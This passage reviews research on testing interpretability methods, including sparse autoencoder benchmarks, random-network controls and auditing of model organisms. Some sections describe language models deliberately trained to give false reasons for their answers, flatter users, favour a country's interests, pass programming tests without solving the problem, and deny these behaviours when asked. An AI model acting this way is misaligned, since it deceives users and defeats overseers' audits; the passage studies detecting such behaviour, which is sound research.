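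Synthetic data can also be too easy. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same kind of SAE on many networks and counted dead features, those that never activate. They found almost none on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the networks with many dead features, some activation values are large and nearly constant across inputs. If one value is always about 1,000 and the rest vary around zero by about 1, a feature that gives the large value a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10 and never activates. For AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training cut the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%.

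SynthSAEBench adds a constant of size 0.5 to activations with an average size of 28, so it would hardly reveal this problem. That matters little for language models, since Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried. An engineer working on a protein model should be more cautious about a pass on this benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they depend on each other, and that some real features may not be single directions.

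### Random directions in a real language model

To study real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions never change. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the random encoder determines what each feature responds to, apart from a threshold, and the decoder learns as usual.

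They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four scores. Variance explained measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input. The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a written description of a feature, which texts activate it, and random guessing scores 0.5. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. The editing test replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. This should change the model's answer about which country the city is in, but not its answers about other facts, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages how well the edit meets these two goals.

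The table shows three of these scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score. The frozen decoder was the best baseline on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

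The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature, but a direction can be useful at a lower similarity.

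The interpretability score depends on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder versions have a trained encoder, so the soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training, is weak evidence about random features. The frozen encoder is a better control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The score therefore distinguishes trained features from random ones, though less sharply than one might hope. Some random features received specific descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

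The editing score gives about half marks to an edit that changes nothing, because such an edit leaves the other facts alone. On Llama-3 8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. Comparing editing scores on that model can therefore hardly show whether an SAE is good.

Korznikov and colleagues also draw a doubtful conclusion about TopK. They call its success on synthetic data an artifact of the simplified setup because its frozen versions did nearly as well as the trained one on Gemma-2 2B. But if these scores can't establish that an SAE has found true features, they also can't establish that TopK failed to find them.

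The evidence about reconstruction is much stronger. Directions drawn at random, with the same overall spread as the real activations, explained 57% of the variance, and the soft-frozen ones explained 79%. The synthetic test shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the features. This experiment shows that wrong directions can also explain most of the variance in real activations, so the failure carries over. The recorded features in the synthetic test are correct because the researchers built the activations from them. The SAEs that missed them had not found an equally good alternative, since they left a third of the variance unexplained. Good reconstruction therefore does not prove that an SAE has found the true features. How many features SAEs miss in real models is still unknown, because the 7–9% figure comes from synthetic activations that may be more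 crowded than real ones.

### Testing the scores against known features

Researchers often choose between SAEs using SAEBench, a collection of scores that includes probing and editing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's developers, checked three of its scores on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where he could calculate how close each SAE came to the true features. He also built a perfect SAE, whose directions are the 4,096 most common true features and whose strengths are always exact.

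Besides probing, he tested two scores that work by deleting features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted association, for example because every doctor in its training data was male. It then deletes the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks that other classifiers are affected less. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, for features that the SAEs were wide enough to learn. A good score should correlate strongly with the MCC.

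| Score | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (uses 1, 4 or 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (deletes 10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (deletes 10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting of 10 deleted features, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is probably because the perfect SAE has only one feature for the unwanted concept, so deleting nine more can't remove any more of that concept and may damage something else. Penalizing a perfect answer breaks the fair-scoring condition, and Chanin recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP. When he deleted 500 features on Gemma-2 2B, both scores also fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

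Probing did reasonably well, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from excellent ones. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing is also noisy. Chanin repeated the one-feature test on an unchanged SAE and found that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but their comparison may still be too imprecise to show that the two are equally good.

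Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing scores in this way, because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe, and synthetic activations don't come from a model that could answer questions about Paris.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the randomization test for saliency maps to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on versions with random weights, some of which kept the trained embeddings (the starting values for each token). A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that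 activate the feature.

For the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. For the smallest models, they scored better for the trained network. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on one-layer transformers in which the interpretability score clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones.

They also tried a control in which a trained model received fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared. Its scores were close to chance. This shows that the random networks' features come from each token having a fixed embedding. In an ordinary random transformer, the word "blue" always starts as the same list of numbers, and later layers pass on much of that information. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "blue", and "the word blue" is a correct description of it.

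The SAE hasn't failed here, and neither had the probe that decoded sentiment from a random BERT. Heap and colleagues make the same point and suggest that a random network may preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of its input. They illustrate both possibilities with toy networks but don't settle which one explains the results. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a feature responds to something describable, but it can't show by itself that training produced the feature.

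Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained model, this spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. But the spread was also high in the control, where the features were close to meaningless, so it has to be interpreted together with the description score.

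Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for cases like this, where a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. They distinguish four reasons an explanation can go wrong: chance, such as too few samples or too many comparisons; a type of explanation that can't fit the system; several explanations that fit equally well; and a measurement of something other than what the researcher claims. The last applies best to Heap and colleagues' result. The score measures whether people can describe a feature, but researchers have used it to support claims about what the network learned, and collecting more data would not fix that mismatch.

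Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing every result with the same analysis on randomized networks. Suppose an SAE's features score 0.85 on a trained network, and the scores on 20 randomized versions range from 0.77 to 0.83 with an average of 0.80. If training made no difference, the trained network would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, so the difference is probably real. But it is only 0.05, whereas comparing 0.85 with the chance level of 0.5 would attribute a gain of 0.35 to training. When Méloux and colleagues used such a test on probes, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

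The comparison tests different things depending on what the researcher randomizes. Replacing every weight tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings tests whether a feature was already present in them before any layer processed them, and randomizing a single block of layers tests whether the feature depends on that block. A researcher doesn't need any of these comparisons to find out whether an activation contains the word "blue", but needs at least the one that keeps the embeddings to support a claim that layer 12 computes an abstract idea of sadness.

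## Language models trained to follow a hidden rule

To test whether interpretability methods can uncover hidden behaviour, researchers use model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to behave in a known way. The name comes from biology, where people study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals. Synthetic activations and random networks don't suit this test, because synthetic activations have known features but no behaviour, and a random network has learned nothing that an auditor would want to find. Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it recommends Italian food, for instance, whenever somebody asks about dinner. An investigator who doesn't know about the behaviour then tries to identify it, with or without an interpretability method. The method does well if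 investigators who have it succeed more often than those who don't.

A person can investigate each model organism only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers now mostly use language models as investigators. Researchers can confirm what a model organism does by reading its replies, but they don't know how it computes them. They can therefore use it to test claims about behaviour, but not claims about a detailed circuit.

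### Decision trees in a small language model

Each of the 720 models in *Pando* gives yes-or-no answers according to a decision tree. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a safety policy. For cars, the input lists ten facts, such as the brand, the price and whether the car is new or used. A tree of depth 1 uses one fact ("yes if the car is used"). A tree of depth 4 uses four facts and has 15 branching points. The researchers drew the trees at random and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples of each tree's decisions. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate.

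The investigator, GPT-5.1, sees ten random inputs with the model's answers and writes down a rule that fits them. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The researchers then repeat this with the same ten examples plus the output of one interpretability tool.

An investigator could also ask the model for its reasons. If the model would state its rule when asked, a tool that looks inside it may seem useful even though a prompt could have given the investigator the same information. *Pando* calls this the elicitation confounder and controls for it by training a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give only the answer, and a third to give a false reason from a second tree that uses entirely different facts. A model in the last group that rejects a car because of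 its price might say "no, because color = White". The investigator gets the reason by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" and letting the model continue.

### How much looking inside can add

*Pando* includes a proof that limits how much a tool can help:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here *D* is the set of ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has *X* and the information in brackets. *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about *Y* for somebody who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation is true and complete, no uncertainty remains, so *I* is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

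Suppose the ten examples contain only used BMWs, which the model accepts, and new Toyotas, which it rejects. The rule could be "used" or "BMW", and the model gives no explanation. If brand and condition vary independently in the other cars, the two rules give different answers for half of them. The best predictor can only guess on that half but gets the other half right, so its accuracy is 75%. A tool that identifies the right fact raises this to 100%. *I* is ½ × ln 2, or about 0.35, so the formula's upper bound on the gain is 42 points, and the actual gain is 25.

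The formula describes the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 may do worse. A useless tool can lower its score by distracting it, and a tool can also raise its score just by helping it make better use of the ten examples. The researchers therefore included a program that uses neither a language model nor the network's internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest.

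### Which tools helped

The gradient tool scores each fact by how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to the tokens that state it. Relevance patching (RelP) does this with a modified backward pass, much as LRP does for images. The logit lens uses the activations at each layer to list the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The SAE tool lists the features that most affect the answer, with automatically generated descriptions. Circuit tracing produces a graph of features leading from the input to the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that the investigator predicted correctly.

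| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with tree voting instead of a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

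When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Tree voting did about as well as the plain gradient without looking inside the model, so an investigator could gain 3 points just by knowing that the rule is a small tree. But the gradient methods also provide information that the examples don't. For models without explanations, RelP's predicted rules scored an F1 of 78% for naming the right facts, compared with 68% for tree voting and 62% for the language model with only the examples.

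They also examined the tools' output directly, without an investigator, on 80 of the car models, scoring each fact by how strongly a tool pointed to it. Whether the fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the fact and its value explained, but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. SAE features had a similar problem. A feature described as "car brands and models" can be active whenever the text names a brand, whether or not the rule uses the brand, so the description may be correct without helping to predict the model's decisions.

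### Is Pando a favourable setting?

The failures of the logit lens and SAEs meet most of the five conditions. An auditor needs to predict what a model will do, so the test is relevant. The researchers checked which facts each model used by varying every fact 10,000 times while holding the others fixed. Poor prompts are an unlikely cause, because the direct measurement shows the same weakness. The researchers also had Claude Code, a programming agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including some based on SAE features, and ended up only 1 to 2 points ahead of RelP. The failure of circuit tracing is harder to interpret. Its output was so long that the researchers filtered and cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and the direct measurement didn't include it.

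*Pando* accepts that a decision tree is an artificial rule, but argues that its negative results still give a lower bound on the difficulty of real auditing. This is the easy-case argument again, so it holds only if the testbed is easier than real auditing in every respect that matters to the tool.

*Pando* is easier because the rule is short, is known to exist, and depends only on facts stated in the input. The dependence on stated facts especially suits gradient methods, since each fact corresponds to a few tokens that they can score. Their success may not carry over to behaviours that depend on a user's tone or the drift of a long conversation, which don't correspond to a few specific tokens.

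The setting may be harder for SAEs. The ones tested were trained on the ordinary Gemma model, before it had learned any of these rules, so they may have no feature for "used and cheaper than $30,000", an arbitrary combination that people rarely write about. One version of the fine-tuning mixed in one general text example for every four about cars, to keep the model's representations close to those the SAEs had learned. Even then, using the SAEs worked about as well as using no tool. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning had made the old features unusable, but it doesn't show what an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model would find.

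### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Model organisms can also be too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that a simple comparison can reveal what a model organism learned, even from text that has nothing to do with it. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

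δⱼ = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned, j − h_original, j)

One method converted this difference into the tokens it most resembles. The other, called steering, added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about the science of cake baking. Across the kinds of model organism, 20% to 80% of the first method's top twenty tokens were relevant to what the model had learned.

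The 33 organisms included models with false beliefs, models trained on bad medical or financial advice, models that hide a secret word, and one with a preference for cats. Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the tokens and steered text from the activation differences and let it send five prompts to the models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. Without the activation differences, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

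They suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning text is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always adding a little "cake" to its activations. To test this, they removed the trace by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, if δ points along the first of two coordinates, and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 2) and the original is (1, 5), the result is (1, 2). This made predictions on the fine-tuning texts worse for all three models they tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text for two of them, as expected if the trace were overfitting. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but it also got worse when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

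The trace became much weaker when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data, even with only one unrelated text for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts, the investigator no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the subject. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

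A method can pass a test on a narrowly fine-tuned model by detecting what all the training texts had in common, but a behaviour that emerges during broad training may leave no such trace. The pass is still evidence that the method would help someone who downloads a customised version of a public model and wants to know what the customisation was about, because that person has both models and is looking for this kind of trace.

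### The same quirk planted in different ways

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated data into the training set to make model organisms more realistic. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more generally how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods for each quirk. The quirks were false facts about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

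| Training method | What the model learns from | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript distillation | Conversations in which the assistant shows the quirk | With and without unrelated data |
| Synthetic documents | Articles, advertisements and other texts that mention the quirk indirectly | With and without unrelated data |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) after the model is finished | Pairs of replies, where the preferred one shows the quirk | With and without unrelated data |
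| Integrated DPO | The model's original preference data, with under 2.5% of the pairs changed or added | One |

Integrated DPO is the most realistic because it approximates a quirk that comes from a small part of the normal training data. It requires the original data, which OLMo's developers had published. With repeats and variations, the researchers made 61 models. They also made 96 "student" models by distillation, training each on replies written by a model of the other type that already had the quirk.

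A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. On those prompts, the OLMo versions showed the cake quirk in about 30% of answers, the Italian-food quirk in about 12% and the submarine quirk in about 77%. The models rarely showed the quirks on other prompts. An investigator who saw only ordinary replies could rarely guess the quirk, except for submarine models trained on documents, which the researchers excluded from the main results.

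They then applied four tools to the difference in activations between each model and the one it came from: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens (a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information) and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations.

The scores varied widely between training methods, although the quirks were equally strong. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another, and often between OLMo and Gemma, so a tool that works better on document-trained than on conversation-trained models with one quirk may do the reverse with another. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the scores little, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences. The submarine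 quirk was also harder to find when a language model had written the training data from scratch than when the researchers had adapted existing conversations.

Two results were more consistent. Quirks in integrated DPO models were usually among the hardest to find with activation oracles and steering, though the logit lens did comparatively well on the integrated Italian-food model. Distillation also made quirks harder to find. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in the directly trained models and 16% in their students. The rate was under 6% for students of DPO-trained models and about 11% for the integrated DPO models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original fine-tuning data's unnatural style makes quirks easier to find, and that students avoid this style because they learn from the teacher's ordinary writing.

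Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data had no dependable effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it made the quirk much harder to find in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four. The two studies used different tools and kinds of training, but differences in the strength of the quirk may also explain part of the conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant texts fixed, so mixing also weakened their models' belief in the false facts, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength equal. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because in some of Minder and colleagues' models the trace weakened much more than the belief did. About a third of the unrelated conversations that Szablewski and colleagues drew on were duplicates, which may have made the mixture less varied than they intended.

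### Larger models that deny their behaviour

The quirks in these experiments are harmless and the models are tiny. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, each to have one of 14 more worrying behaviours. Some flatter every user, others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others write programs that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. The researchers taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviours, because many had done so when asked.

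This second stage also came in two versions. In one, the model learned from evasive replies to questions that had previously made it confess. In the other, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also penalised the confessions, and the models became more secretive.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It finished with ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows how the average success rate changed when Sheshadri and colleagues added one of five tools that use the model's activations, including SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles.

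| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to deny it | Change from looking inside |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive replies | About 7 points higher |
| Conversations | Evasive replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Looking inside would have seemed helpful to a researcher who had built only the first kind of model and harmful to one who had built only the last kind. But the behaviours in *AuditBench* varied in strength across the training variants, so, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, the differences in results may reflect how visible the behaviour is as well as how readable the model is.

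The most successful tools used no activations. With these tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, and the investigator receives all the replies. The best one gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the overall success rate to 58%. It reached 87% on models trained with documents and evasive replies, but on models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Document-trained models seem to reveal the hidden rule when they write documents, so this tool's success also depends on the training recipe.

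Some failures came from the investigator rather than the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, SAE features about AI governance helped it find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. *AuditBench* scores therefore measure a tool together with a particular investigator, and a better investigator might do better with the same features.

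The scoring can also be unfair because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks Llama already had. An investigator might report one of these and get no credit because nobody had planted it. Allowing ten guesses makes this less likely to matter, and *Pando*'s exact rules avoid it.

### Passes and failures that depend on the recipe

The results in *The Model Organism Lottery* make an activation oracle look fairly promising on directly trained models and poor on distilled students with equally strong quirks. If its developers test it only on directly trained models, a pass may show little more than that their training recipe leaves readable traces, because an easy recipe raises the chance that a bad method passes. A failure on students alone doesn't refute activation oracles either, because a hard recipe lowers the chance that a good method passes. To know whether a test result carries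 over to a deployed model, an engineer would have to know whether that model acquired its behaviour in a way that resembles distillation, integrated DPO or something else.

For most behaviours of interest, nobody knows which training recipe produces the most realistic test models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they can't tell which of their training variants best resembles future models, and recommend testing on many. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend this, and suggest making the quirks equally strong and including some distilled students as hard cases. If a method fails on models from every recipe, it is harder to blame the failure on any one recipe. If it succeeds only on document-trained models, it is most likely detecting traces of the documents.

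Fine-tuned rules are in some ways easier to find than natural behaviour. The auditor can usually compare the model with its version from before fine-tuning, and Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally did better with this comparison. For a behaviour that developed gradually throughout training, there is no such earlier model to compare against. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the model, while natural behaviour may be more spread out. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks planted earlier in training to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this.

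But a natural behaviour might be easier to find in some respects. A model that has learned from millions of conversations to flatter users may represent flattery as a general concept. An SAE could have a feature for that concept, but is unlikely to have one for a random tree about cars. Natural behaviour may also show up in many situations, whereas the Italian-food models showed their preference in only about one in eight answers about food, and almost never elsewhere. A model trained with KTO to deny one behaviour may also hide it better than a model not trained to hide anything.

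The lower-bound argument in *Pando* is therefore more convincing for some tools than for others. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which facts the input contained. The same problem is likely with natural behaviour, since any prompt mentions many things that don't affect the answer. The SAE's old features failed for the same reason, but the SAE may also have failed because its dictionary was made before the rule existed. An auditor can avoid that second problem by training an SAE on the model under investigation.

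## Telling a testbed artifact from a real failure

An activation oracle may find a quirk in one model and miss an equally strong quirk in that model's distilled student. An engineer can't tell from the score alone whether the tool or the way the model was made is at fault. To find out, the engineer can test each of the five conditions in a separate experiment.

| Condition | Question | Experiment |
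|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the intended use require what the test demands? | Have somebody do the intended job with the method's output, and see whether the error spoils the result |
| Correct answer | Does intervening on the network confirm the recorded answer? | Change the parts that the answer names, then the parts it leaves out, and check that only the named ones matter |
| Unique answer | Would another answer predict the same interventions? | Predict new interventions from the recorded answer and from the method's answer, and compare the two |
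| Fair scoring | Does a positive control pass while noise fails? | Score the recorded answer, a method known to solve the task, and random output |
| Carry-over | If we change only the suspect property of the testbed, does the failure persist? | Build a second testbed that differs in that property and nothing else |

Kim and colleagues ran a relevance experiment when they checked whether saliency maps show which of four networks rely only on the letter.

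### Checking the recorded answer

The recorded answer is most doubtful when it comes from people's idea of how to do the task. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained BERT on multiple-choice questions about a text. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A human annotator would mark the question's words as important because a person needs them, but a method that gave them little importance might be right about this model. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions, since it could use a question and still reach the answer it would have given without one.

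Ju and colleagues make a similar point about consistency tests, in which some researchers replace a few words with synonyms and call a method unreliable if its scores change a lot while the prediction stays the same. The scores may change because the network reached the same prediction in a different way. With only two possible predictions, even random reasoning would give the same one half the time. Before blaming the method, a tester would have to show that the network processes both sentences in the same way.

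Two answers can also fit all the available data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model write "el" then fits both "doctor" and "male". The difference matters because only "doctor" suggests that the model infers gender from the profession. If the answer key lists "doctor" and the method returns "male", nobody can call that a failure before testing the model on sentences about female doctors or male nurses.

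### Positive controls and noise

The simplest positive control is to score the recorded answer, as Chanin did when he found the fault in SCR by scoring a perfect SAE. But this control can't show that any method could find the answer from the information it receives. To show that, the tester needs a reference method that starts from the same information as the method under test, as the TopK SAE did in the test with 3,200 synthetic features.

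Controls can also show whether a low score reflects the method or the test setup. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the properties that people associate with a word from BERT's embedding of that word. On one dataset, the method scored 0.25 out of 1. Predicting the properties from the properties themselves scored only 0.27, so 0.25 was close to the highest score the setup allowed.

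Their noise controls are less clear. Random numbers in place of the properties scored 0.01, and shuffled properties scored 0.10. Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled score as nearly the same as the real one, which is hard to reconcile with the real score of 0.25. Their better evidence is that the score fell only to 0.23 when they replaced each word's correct categories with random ones and left its other properties alone. A tester should therefore include answers that are wrong in the respect that matters, because a metric can give pure noise a low score and still score these almost as high as correct answers.

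A scorer can also favour methods that resemble it. Ju and colleagues compared three ways of scoring how important a word is to a sentiment classifier. One deletes the word and measures the change in the prediction, one replaces it with likely alternatives from BERT, and HEDGE hides the surrounding words behind padding. They ranked the methods by removing the words each one rated important and measuring how far the prediction moved. The deleting method won when the scorer deleted words, the replacing method won when the scorer replaced them, and HEDGE came last in both cases but won when the scorer used padding. A positive control that works the same way as the scorer could pass because of that resemblance, so it can't show that the scoring is fair.

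### Finding the cause

The carry-over experiment requires a possible cause to test. For example, a tester who thinks EAP did badly on InterpBench because the benchmark's networks have tiny gradients could train networks on the same programs but stop while the networks are still unsure of their answers. If EAP's score recovers, the tiny gradients caused the failure, and the engineer only has to measure whether the target network has them too. If it doesn't recover, the tester needs another possible cause to test.

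A failure is more convincing if we know its cause and can show that cause in the target networks. Sixt and colleagues did this for the z⁺ rule by proving that the later layers' influence on the map fades, then measuring that effect in trained image networks.

Repeated failure is also good evidence of a real failure, provided that the testbeds were built in unrelated ways. In the earlier calculation with an easy testbed, one failure lowered the probability that a method works from 0.5 to 0.2. A second failure on an independent testbed of the same difficulty would lower it to about 0.06. But if both testbeds share the peculiarity that caused the first failure, the second failure leaves the probability at 0.2. Failures on ten transformers from one compiler may therefore be little more evidence than a failure on one of them.

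### Can patching create a variable?

A dispute about DAS, the method that learns which directions in a network's activations to swap between two runs, is a hard case for this procedure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can change the output through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values:

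h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals *x* and doesn't depend on h₁. h₂ is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on 1 and patching in values from a run on 5.

| Patched direction | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
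| h₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching the mix changes the sum h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1. As a result, h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2, a value h₂ never has on ordinary inputs. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which makes it look as though the mix normally carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. They used DAS to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first, and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching one direction in MLP layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, removed 46.7% of the preference, while patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%.

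This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect the output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect of patching fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. As a positive control, they found a direction in the residual stream and patched it. This removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. A similar removal reduced the effect only to 127.5%.

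### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the output depends only on the component of the hidden values along (0, 2, 1). The component of h₃ in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this component gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even h₃ as an illusion.

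This objection depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the patch gives exactly 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the illusory effect even larger, but that is wrong for this network. Even with rescaling, the test can't tell the good direction from the bad one here, because removing the ineffective part of the mix of h₁ and h₂ leaves the same line, so the mix passes too.

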